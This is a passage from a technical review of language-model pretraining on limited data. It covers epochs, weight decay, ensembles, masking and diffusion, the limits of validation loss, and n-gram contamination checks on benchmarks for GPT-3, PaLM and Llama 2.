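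A bigger model should therefore also repeat a fixed corpus less. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 with 127 million parameters to 4 with 2 billion, but barely changed if the corpus grew with the model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a similar pattern when they mixed 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text with general web text. A model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes over the specialist text than with 8, but for a model with 520 million, 8 passes gave a loss about half a nat lower than 16 and took half the training.

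### Weight decay

In the usual implementation of weight decay, each update shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant. Developers commonly set this constant to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter changed only by weight decay would then take about 6,900 updates to halve. With a constant of 3.2, it would take about 220.

Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters toward zero during training. A pattern that recurs throughout the corpus keeps pushing the relevant parameters back up, but a detail peculiar to one passage does so only when the model reads that passage again. Stronger decay therefore erases more of what the model learned from that detail. This is similar to preferring small coefficients in regression, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

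Kim and colleagues studied how to train models on 200 million tokens when computing power is unlimited. With the usual weight decay, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. When they tuned the weight decay, the best value for both models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, and they estimated that the usual method would need 2.09 times as much text to match the tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

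These results support the 2023 researchers' guess that extra parameters do harm only when regularisation is too weak. They also suggest that variance was a large part of the bigger models' error. But the evidence is indirect, because weight decay also changes how training proceeds.

### Averaging several models

Ensembles measure variance more directly. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting parameters and with the text in a different order. To predict the next token, they averaged the models' scores for each possible token, then converted the averages into probabilities. Averaging partly cancels the errors that differ between models but leaves the errors they share.

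An ensemble of unlimited size, made up of models with 300 million parameters each, had an estimated loss of 3.34 nats. The fitted curve gives about 3.60 for one of these models and 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models also had a loss below 3.43.

Averaging scores in this way gives exactly the central prediction in the bias-variance decomposition for cross-entropy. The variance term is therefore the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. Here it is about a quarter of a nat, even with well-chosen weight decay. It includes only the variance from random starting points and the order of the text, not the variance between different samples of text.

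Yang and colleagues use a simplified regression model to explain why averaging helps most late in training. For squared error, the expected loss of an ensemble of *K* models is

shared error + (error of one model − shared error)/*K*,

where the shared error is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. If one model's error is 1.0 and the shared error is 0.6, four models together have an error of 0.7. In the case Yang and colleagues solve, with as many parameters as examples and no noise, one model's error eventually grows as the square root of training time, while the shared error stays bounded. All the late growth in error is then variance between models.

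Their experiments on language models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. With averaging, the validation loss reached its minimum later and rose less afterward. On 100 million tokens, four models together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, using the same amount of computing power.

Kim and colleagues also found that the best ensembles are made up of models that each overfit slightly. As a rule of thumb, they trained each member for twice as many epochs as would be best for a single model, with half the weight decay. This makes sense if longer training lowers bias and averaging removes much of the added variance.

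Their best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. They extrapolated that this figure would reach 5.17 if the number and size of the models were unlimited. An ensemble takes more computation to use than a single member, because every member has to process the text. But they also trained a single model with 300 million parameters on the original corpus plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

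### Masking, noise and diffusion

Another way to reduce overfitting is to change the text a little each time the model trains on it. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, choosing different positions in each epoch, while the model still had to predict the original tokens. A run of 20 tokens then stays unchanged only 4% of the time. Relying on an exact run of words will usually fail, so training favours patterns that still work when some words are wrong.

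The table gives the lowest validation loss for several such changes to the same model with 150 million parameters. Combining changes did better still.

| Change to training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens behind a mask | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half the sequences from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
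| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |

The best combination, which used a lower rate of random replacement with right-to-left reading and more distant predictions, reached 3.805. But these experiments used a weight decay of only 0.033. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added masked inputs to models that already had strong weight decay, and the benefit was much smaller. On 100 million tokens, it ranged from 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that on corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Weight decay can apparently provide much of the benefit that masking gives a weakly regularised model.

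Masked-diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and the proportion of hidden tokens varies from nearly none to all. They therefore rarely face the same prediction problems again when a text is repeated, unlike an ordinary, or autoregressive, model, which faces the same ones in every epoch.

*Dual-Objective Language Models* (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025) trained 50 models on different mixtures of the two tasks. Each model had 470 million parameters and processed 32 billion tokens, counting repeats, so a model that saw its data 128 times had only 250 million unique tokens. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

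| Repetitions | Autoregressive only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 |

Ordinary autoregressive (left-to-right) training did not overfit with up to about 16 repetitions of the corpus, well above the common choice of four. In that range, adding a small share of diffusion training made little difference to autoregressive predictions. At 128 repetitions, the best mixture was one-eighth autoregressive training, equivalent to 16 passes over the corpus on that task.

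These models also used the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, which may exaggerate the benefit of diffusion. Xu and colleagues compared diffusion and autoregressive models at that setting, with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. The diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the diffusion loss to 3.48 and the autoregressive loss to 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two models were about equal. Xu and colleagues conclude that weak regularisation of autoregressive models largely explains the advantage earlier researchers reported for diffusion.

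These tests of weight decay, ensembles, masking and diffusion used individual models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. The remedies are therefore less well supported at large scale than the finding that four epochs do little harm, which holds for models of up to 8.7 billion parameters.

### Repetition in large training runs

Developers of large models tend to repeat selected sources, such as mathematics or carefully chosen web pages, within a much larger corpus, so the spacing between copies may matter as well as their number. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues found in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) that a model with 100 million parameters lost most of the advantage it had gained from training on a text after it trained on another 1 to 5 billion tokens.

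They then trained such a model repeatedly on 800 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with different amounts of web text. The model's score on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs when each epoch had 850 million tokens in total, and after about 175 when each had 1.6 billion. Longer gaps between repeats were not the only reason the web text helped, because adding just 50 million tokens of it greatly improved the score while hardly changing the gap. Chai and Xiong controlled for the amount of text and found that repeating one part of a corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out.

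Repeating a small part of the corpus many times can harm a model's performance even if the rest is not repeated. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cites an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly degraded performance. In fine-tuning, however, several epochs on a few long reasoning examples can work better than one epoch on many more, according to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

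Little has been published about how often large pretraining runs repeat their data. Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text with 120 billion parameters, trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens, which gives a *z* of about 3.7. Its developers stopped when the validation loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. The 2023 researchers saw similar rises at the start of new epochs in their own runs, but the loss soon started falling again, so they think Galactica could have trained for longer. According to Zuo and colleagues, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 limited repetition to between four and seven passes, and Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data for Phi-4. The makers of the leading commercial models have published little about how often their models train on each source, so outsiders cannot calculate *z* for them.

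## What validation loss measures when the training data cover almost everything

Galactica's developers stopped training because the loss on their validation text had risen slightly. How much such a rise matters depends on the validation text, which has to be new to the model and resemble what people will use the model for. Both conditions are harder to meet when the training corpus includes a large part of what people have written.

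### Entropy and divergence

If *p* is the true probability of each possible next token and *q* is the probability the model gives it, the model's expected loss is −Σ *p* ln *q*. Adding and subtracting Σ *p* ln *p* splits this into

expected loss = −Σ *p* ln *p* + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

The first term is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the text and the model, which is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Qiu and colleagues use the same split in their analysis of prequential coding.

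Suppose there are three possible next tokens with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The expected loss is 1.06 nats. Entropy accounts for 1.03 of that, so further training can reduce the loss by at most 0.03, which is the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

A developer observes only the total loss, not how much of it is entropy. A model might have a loss of 1.0 on legal notices with an entropy of 0.5, and a loss of 3.1 on poems with an entropy of 3.0. Its loss is about three times as high on the poems, but its predictions of them are much closer to optimal, because that loss exceeds the entropy by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the legal notices.

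Nobody knows the entropy of real text. Any model's average loss is an upper bound on it, because the loss is the entropy plus a divergence that can't be negative. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token for one corpus, but this is a language model's loss, so the entropy could be lower.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tried to find the lowest possible loss by giving four models more and more of a text before asking them to predict what came next. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters. On poetry, it was much higher and seemed to level off. Scheibner et al. could not tell whether poetry is inherently less predictable or the models had trained on less of it.

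With more than a thousand characters of context, three of the four models had almost the same loss on web text. They may all be close to the lowest possible loss, or they may share the same weaknesses. Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's loss with the loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. The two agreed closely for three of the models, but they can agree even when a model is far from the lowest possible loss. For example, if a text alternates between A and B forever, its entropy is zero. A model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on this text, which is also the loss it would have if its probabilities were correct.

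Extrapolation from smaller training runs is no more reliable, since the two fits of the Chinchilla formula disagree about the irreducible loss.

The choice of unit can even change which of two kinds of text has the higher loss. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish texts published between 1800 and 1918. Their loss per token was about 0.15 nats higher on transcribed literary works than on scanned material, mostly periodicals. Their loss per byte was lower on the literary works, because the tokens in those works were longer.

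Validation loss is still a good way to rank models on a given kind of text, as long as their losses are measured on the same text and in the same unit. The entropy is then the same for any two models, so the difference in their expected losses is exactly the difference in their divergences. But validation loss is a poor measure of how much the models have left to learn.

### More text of the same kind

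A random slice of a web crawl has the same mixture of websites, subjects and dates as the rest of the crawl. A low loss on it shows that the model can predict more text from that mixture. It doesn't test how well the model predicts next year's news or private letters, and it is a weak test of anything rare. If proofs make up 0.1% of the slice, reducing the model's loss on proofs by one nat lowers the average by 0.001 nats. In Kocur's validation set, literary works made up about 1% of the tokens, and leaving them out would have changed the average loss by no more than 0.002 nats.

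As the training set takes up more of a fixed collection of texts, the loss on the held-out texts describes the model's performance on a smaller share of that collection. Suppose the collection has 1,000 texts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that, however many texts the model trains on, its loss averages 2.0 nats per token on those texts and 2.6 on the held-out ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between held-out texts.

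| Texts in training | Texts held out | Average loss on all 1,000 | Excess over training loss | Standard error for new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 2.300 | 0.300 | 0.02 |
| 900 | 100 | 2.060 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| 990 | 10 | 2.006 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | no estimate |

The excess in the fourth column is the generalisation gap for the collection as a whole. It disappears when the model has trained on all 1,000 texts, because no others remain. The model's loss on a text from outside the collection would still be 2.6. The held-out set also becomes a worse guide to that figure as it shrinks. Ten texts are enough to measure the loss on those ten, but they give only a rough estimate for other texts of the same kind.

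If a model only has to predict the texts in the collection, the best predictor is a lookup table. It stores all 1,000 texts and gives each a probability of 1/1,000 before it sees any tokens. Identifying the right text adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the loss, and the tokens after that add nothing. If each text has 500 tokens, the average loss is 0.014 nats per token. But the table gives any text outside the collection a probability of zero, so its loss on that text is infinite.

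The entropy in the decomposition thus depends on whether the source is the finite collection of texts or the process by which people write such texts. The collection has an entropy of 0.014 nats per token, while the entropy of the process might be a hundred times higher. Memorising the whole collection is ideal for predicting text drawn from it, but does not help to predict new texts that people write.

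Real models are very different from the lookup table. For ten billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, the table's loss would be 0.023 nats per token, whereas large models have losses of around 2 nats per token on ordinary text. Real models also have far too little capacity to store their training corpora.

If a model had trained on every existing text, three kinds of generalisation would still be uncertain. The first is to text that people have not written yet, such as tomorrow's news. The second is to text that someone could have written but nobody did. For example, there are 81 trillion ways to multiply one seven-digit number by another. At ten tokens each, they would fill 810 trillion tokens, more than the 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for all usable public text. That text could not contain them all, so a model that multiplies such numbers reliably must have learned a method. The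 third is to uses other than predicting text, such as repairing a program or answering a patient's question.

Developers have not reached this limit. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of up to 40 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 4 models, which is about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate even if no tokens were repeated. But current corpora already cover almost every *kind* of public text, though not every text. This creates nearly the same problem for a random held-out slice, because most documents in it closely resemble documents in the training set.

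### Near-copies on both sides of the split

If a validation text has a copy in the training set, the model's loss on it partly measures memorisation. A model that has memorised a text can have a loss on it far below the entropy, because it can reproduce the writer's word choices.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) searched four datasets for documents that shared most of their wording. In the web corpus C4, 4.6% of validation documents had a near-copy in the training set, and in the news corpus RealNews, 14.35% did. Both datasets had already been partly deduplicated. Many of the near-copies in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

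Lee and colleagues then measured the perplexity of existing models on validation examples with and without near-copies in training:

| Model | Whole validation set | With near-copies | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, news sentences | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base, news articles | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL, news articles | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

The last two columns differ by 0.13 nats for the smaller GROVER model and 0.21 nats for the larger, so the larger model appears to gain more from the copies.

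Some of this difference could arise because text that people copy, such as a template, is repetitive and therefore easier to predict even for a model that hasn't trained on it. One can check this with models trained without the copies. Lee and colleagues trained new models on C4 with duplicates removed and compared them with models trained on the original corpus. The new models did significantly worse on validation texts that had copies in the original corpus. On texts without copies, the smaller new models did about as well as those trained on the original corpus.

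In a recent measurement with a similar control, Wang and Kanamori held out two sets of Wikipedia-derived text, one clean and one with unusually high overlap with the training text. After one pass over the training text, a 50-million-parameter model's loss was 0.129 nats lower on the high-overlap set than on the clean one. After 48 passes, the gap was 0.579 nats. A model of the same size that trained on as many tokens as the 48-pass model, but none from this source, had a gap of only 0.074 nats. Most of the 0.579-nat gap therefore came from training on the overlapping text.

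Near-copies can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose that 5% of the texts in a validation set have near-copies in the training data. Model A has a loss of 1.0 on the copied texts and 3.00 on the rest, for an average of 2.90. Model B has memorised more and has a loss of 0.5 on the copied texts and 3.01 on the rest, for an average of 2.88. A developer who compares the averages would choose Model B, although it is slightly worse at predicting new text.

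Copies are hard to remove completely. Chen and colleagues took their validation text from a separate part of a web crawl that shared no web addresses with the training text, but 45 documents, about 0.8%, still had an exact copy in the training text. Kocur removed near-identical documents from the Polish corpus, held out 2,944 documents at random, and found that 180 of them had at least half of their five-word sequences in the training set. Some were the same newspaper issue under two catalogue numbers. Kocur moved all 180 into the training set, but notes that the check would miss two editions of a book that differ in spelling.

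It would also miss translations and paraphrases. Kazdan and colleagues compared the directions in which training on different documents would change a model's parameters. In weak models, these directions depended mostly on surface features such as the language or capital letters. In more capable models, a document and its translation pushed the parameters in more similar directions than two unrelated documents did. They also measured how close in meaning each document in a web corpus was to its nearest neighbour, using numerical summaries from another model. In samples of more than 10 million documents, the neighbours were closer than expected from the trend in smaller samples.

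As a corpus grows, a document held out at random is increasingly likely to have a near-equivalent in the training data, and a better model can make more use of it. How much this lowers validation loss is unknown. Kazdan and colleagues did not measure it, and in their training experiments they used exact repeats as a stand-in for text that repeats the same meaning in different words. It is also unclear how much of the effect is worth removing. If a model predicts an English article better because it has trained on the French version, it has learned the facts and can express them in another language, which is a useful kind of generalisation.

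### Splits by source, date and domain

Developers can hold out whole websites, everything after a certain date or an entire kind of text, rather than random documents. The validation text then differs more from the training text. But its entropy may differ too, so a higher loss on it doesn't by itself mean that the model generalises poorly.

A split by source can happen by accident. Kocur points out that a common default in training code is to sort the files by name and hold out the last 1%. In the Polish corpus, this would have put all the transcribed literary works in the validation set, making up about three-quarters of its text. Even with some of those works in the training data, the models' loss was about 0.15 nats per token higher on them. This difference could be mistaken for a failure to learn, and it is large compared with the 0.23-nat drop in loss from more than tripling the number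 of parameters.

A split by date tests a model on events and words that could not have been in its training data. According to Kocur, Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger does not fix this. Kocur's own models are an extreme case. The largest, with 349 million parameters, had a loss of 0.89 bits per byte on words and phrases from before 1918 and 3.95 on later ones. Each word or phrase appeared in a short passage written for the test. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the model answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

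The modern words might have been harder to predict, so Kocur gave the same passages to Bielik, a Polish model trained on modern text. Bielik's loss was lower on the modern words, at 1.26 bits per byte against 1.39 on the others. Subtracting Bielik's difference from the older model's cancels the entropy, which is the same for both models, and leaves about 3.2 bits per byte that come from what the models had trained on. Each set had only 14 terms, and a gap of a century is far larger than the months between a modern model's training and its use.

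Text published after the training cutoff can contain older text, because news sites repost old stories and new books quote old ones. Researchers who split their data by date therefore still need to search for copies. The web also contains more and more writing by language models, which may be unusually easy for other language models to predict.

Validation loss can show a model overfitting in one domain while it is still improving in another. Wang and Kanamori trained models with 50 million parameters on a mixture of formal mathematics, code and general web text. When they doubled the length of training, from 16 passes over the specialist text to 32, the loss on held-out specialist text rose by 0.19 nats while the loss on held-out web text fell by 0.22. Only the specialist text was scarce enough to need so many repeats.

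### Whether lower loss means more ability

People usually use language models to perform tasks rather than to measure the probability of web pages, so the practical value of validation loss depends on how well it predicts performance on those tasks.

The strongest recent evidence that validation loss predicts task performance comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which trained models of different sizes with several methods for stretching a limited supply of text. All the models fell on a single curve of task performance against validation loss, whatever their size or training method. The paper measured accuracy on five of the tasks. On others, such as school mathematics and programming, small models score close to zero, so it measured the loss on the correct answer instead. Those results are less surprising, because they show that one kind of loss predicts another.

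*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models trained repeatedly on the same text. The batch size that gave the lowest validation loss also tended to give the best task results. But accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between saved versions of the same model, so validation loss was more dependable for choosing between training methods.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse throughout.

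They also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training corpora. At the same loss on web text, models trained on one web corpus seemed to score higher on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on another. When the researchers measured the loss on code instead, the order switched. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) suggests choosing validation text that resembles the tasks. In its models with 510 million parameters, the loss on such text correlated strongly with task accuracy, while the average loss on the sources of the training data correlated much less.

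These findings can be reconciled. Lourie and colleagues agree that models with the same pretraining loss tend to do about equally well on tasks. Their 39% counts only tasks that follow a simple curve closely enough to extrapolate, and an average over many tasks can follow such a curve even if most of the individual tasks don't. Whether a trend appears also depends on the range of losses. One reading-comprehension task showed no trend among models with similar losses, but showed one when the losses differed more.

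Validation loss is least informative when two models have similar losses. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Models with lower validation loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss reasoned worse. An improvement in loss on relevant text is good evidence of greater ability if it is large, but not if it is only a few hundredths of a nat.

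### When loss rises and answers improve

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that ordinary language models trained on repeated text kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss had started to rise. A model answers such a question by picking the option with the lowest loss, so only the differences in loss between options matter. Suppose the right answer has a loss of 2.1 and a wrong one 2.0. If further training raises these to 3.0 and 4.0, the model now chooses correctly, even though its loss on the right answer is worse. In the experiments, the gap in loss between right and wrong options kept widening. On programming tests, where models write the answer themselves, performance eventually declined, but usually well after validation loss had started to rise.

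The effect was larger in the fine-tuning experiments of *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The researchers trained three models on worked solutions to problems, varying the number of examples but always using 51,200 updates. They tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
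|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

By 32 epochs, all three models' top predictions matched every token in a sample of the training solutions. Olmo's loss on held-out solutions had risen substantially, so by the usual standard it had overfitted badly, but its accuracy had more than doubled. The two Qwen models, however, got worse with enough repetition, the smaller one sooner.

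Much of the gain may come from models learning to finish their solutions. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their solutions before the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished solution gets no credit. The share of finished solutions also rose proportionally more than accuracy. The researchers also suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the models already had. In support of this, training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Either way, the validation loss measured how closely a model matched another model's wording, which is a poor guide to whether it can solve the problem in its own way.

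In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately overfitted models by training each one for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages, mostly fiction, until its training loss was almost zero. The models then continued other texts by greedy decoding, and human readers compared each result with the original continuation. The table gives perplexity on the opening words of those texts and the share of the longer continuations that readers judged at least as good as the original.

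| Model | Perplexity before | After | At least as good, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

The models did more than copy the fiction. Fewer than 2% of their continuations shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, and blocking such overlaps barely changed the ratings. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) has since reproduced the effect.

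However, the comparison favors hyperfitting because ordinary models tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding. When the original Llama 3.1 8B instead picked randomly among its likelier tokens, a common practice, it scored 38.5%, only about four points below the hyperfitted version. The two were level on shorter continuations. The experiment is good evidence that a model can write well despite a terrible perplexity, but weaker evidence that overfitting is a good way to improve a model.

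The perplexity rose because the models became overconfident. On average, Llama 3.1 8B gave its top-ranked next token a probability of 48% before hyperfitting and 74% afterwards, including in places where that token was wrong. In one football report, a hyperfitted model gave almost no probability to the word "Manchester", so its loss on that word was very high. Once the text had supplied the word, the model could still predict what followed, giving "United" a probability of 93%.

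A single token of this kind can dominate the loss on a whole answer. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens. A confident model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.9 each, but where the reference has "large", it gives nearly all the probability to "big" and only one in a million to "large". That one token has a loss of 13.8 nats, more than the other 99 combined, and raises the average from about 0.11 to 0.24. A less confident model that gives every token a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.22, so it appears better. But when the confident model generates its own answer, it writes "big" and continues, and the answer is just as correct.

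Developers can check how much of a rise in loss is due to this overconfidence by dividing all of the model's scores by the same number, chosen to be greater than one. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which token ranks first. If a suitable number removes most of the rise, the model's top-ranked tokens are about as good as before and only its confidence was wrong.

Overconfidence is harmless only when the model's preferred token is also acceptable. If the model had assigned the same high probability to a 7 where the correct result of a calculation has a 3, the loss would also have been 13.8 nats, but the answer would have been wrong.

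## What contamination checks found in GPT-3, PaLM and later models

Developers with access to the training corpus can check directly whether leaked test questions have inflated a model's benchmark scores. They search the corpus for text from each test question, sort the questions into contaminated and clean, and compare the model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the clean questions.

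### Rules for flagging a question

A web page may contain only part of a question, so researchers search for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. When OpenAI's researchers checked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, they flagged a question if even one of its n-grams occurred in the corpus, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. For most benchmarks, *n* was between 8 and 13 words, with higher values where the questions were longer.

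For PaLM, a 2022 model, Google's researchers used a narrower rule that flags a question only if at least 70% of its 8-grams occur in the corpus (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*).

For example, a 20-word question has 13 8-grams, one starting at each of the first 13 words. Suppose the corpus contains only the first 15 words of the question. Then 8 of the 13 8-grams match, or 62%. GPT-3's rule at *n* = 8 flags the question, and PaLM's does not. The corpus would have to contain the first 17 words for PaLM's rule to flag it.

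For Llama 2, a 2023 model, Meta's researchers measured contamination by token instead. They counted a token as contaminated if it belonged to a run of more than 10 tokens that also occurs in the corpus, allowing up to four mismatches. They called a question "clean" if less than 20% of its tokens were contaminated and "dirty" if at least 80% were. They also measured scores on all "not clean" questions and all "not dirty" questions. If each word is one token, the question in the example is 75% contaminated, so it is neither clean nor dirty.

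### What the developers reported

OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's corpus before training, but a bug left some of them in. Retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the effect afterwards. On a quarter of the benchmarks, their rule flagged more than half of the questions, yet most scores barely changed when they left those questions out. The table gives four results, including the most extreme.

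| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Score on all | On flagged | On clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 2% | 79.3 | 86.2 | 79.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| QuAC (questions about a passage) | 99% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

The seven-point difference on DROP is weak evidence that GPT-3 had memorised answers, because the researchers found that the matches came from the passages, not from the questions or answers. The test supplies the passage anyway, so having trained on it helps little. On QuAC only 38 clean questions remained, too few for a reliable score. On PIQA GPT-3 scored lower on the clean questions, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers therefore suspected that the flagged questions were easier,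 but they could not prove it and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

For PaLM, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tabulate the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean questions. Over ten datasets, in which 20% to 85% of the questions were contaminated, the difference ranged from −5.8 to 3.5 points for the largest PaLM model. For the version with 8 billion parameters it ranged from −0.6 to 4.4. (Their table lists matches of 13 tokens for PaLM, while their text, like Jiang and colleagues, gives *n* = 8. The table also prints the size of the largest model as 405 billion parameters instead of 540 billion.)

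The same table shows differences of 0.9 to 3.1 points for the largest Llama 2 model on HellaSwag and MMLU, and no effect on five other benchmarks. Readers of these reports could reasonably conclude that contamination was common but had little effect on scores.

### Why a small difference can mislead

The difference depends on how many questions the rule flags as well as on how much better the model does on them:

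whole score − clean score = share flagged × (flagged score − clean score).

On PIQA, the flagged questions raised GPT-3's overall score by 0.286 × (89.9 − 79.3), or 3.0 points. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 7 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, but so few were flagged that they raised its overall score by only 0.1 points.

A small difference is good evidence that contamination had little effect if the rule found nearly all the contaminated questions and the clean questions are about as hard as the others. Neither condition is easy to check. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data, and this contamination raises the model's overall score by 3 points. The difference can still vary widely.

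| What the rule flags | Whole score | Clean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 leaked questions | 63.0 | 60.0 | 3.0 |
| Only 50 of them | 63.0 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| All 100, and 400 harmless matches that are harder than average | 63.0 | 68.0 | −5.0 |
| All 100, which were harder than the rest before the leak | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |

In the first three rows, the leak raises the model's accuracy on the 100 questions from 60% to 90%. In the last row, the leak raises it from 30% to 60%, so these questions look like ordinary ones.

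An n-gram search misses a match, as in the second row, when a web page rewords or reformats a question, or when *n* is too large. It also misses semantic duplicates, which give the same solution in other words. False matches come from stock phrases, quotations and source passages. They would do little harm if they affected a random sample of the benchmark's questions, but longer questions have more n-grams that could match and may also be harder.

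Contamination is unlikely to have caused PaLM's −5.8-point difference by making the model worse, so the clean questions were probably easier, or too few to give a stable score. If such effects can lower the difference by nearly six points on one benchmark, they could hide a gain of several points from contamination on another.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility for GPT-3, but argued that bias was unlikely to have cancelled the effect of contamination every time, because so many of the differences were close to zero. They also noted that small models showed similar differences. This reasonably answers the problem in the last row of the table, but doesn't address questions that the search missed.

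### Choosing the rule by its effect

Singh and colleagues call the difference between the whole and clean scores the *estimated performance gain*, and they use it to choose among rules. They reason that a good rule flags questions on which the model has an unfair advantage. They tested four rules on 13 benchmarks, using the four sizes of Llama 1 and the three largest Pythia models.

Their own rule, *longest match*, counts only the longest run of tokens that a question shares with the corpus. Suppose a 20-token question contains two separate 8-token phrases that occur in unrelated documents. A rule that adds up all the matching tokens gives the question a contamination score of 80%, while longest match gives it 40%. Longest match is therefore less likely to wrongly flag a question because it contains stock phrases.

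Each rule also needs a threshold, the contamination score above which a question counts as contaminated. For every model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest value of

*z* = estimated performance gain / (σ/√*N*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions and *N* is the number of clean questions. With 900 clean questions and an accuracy of about 60%, the denominator is 1.6 points, so a gain of 3 points has a *z* of 1.8.

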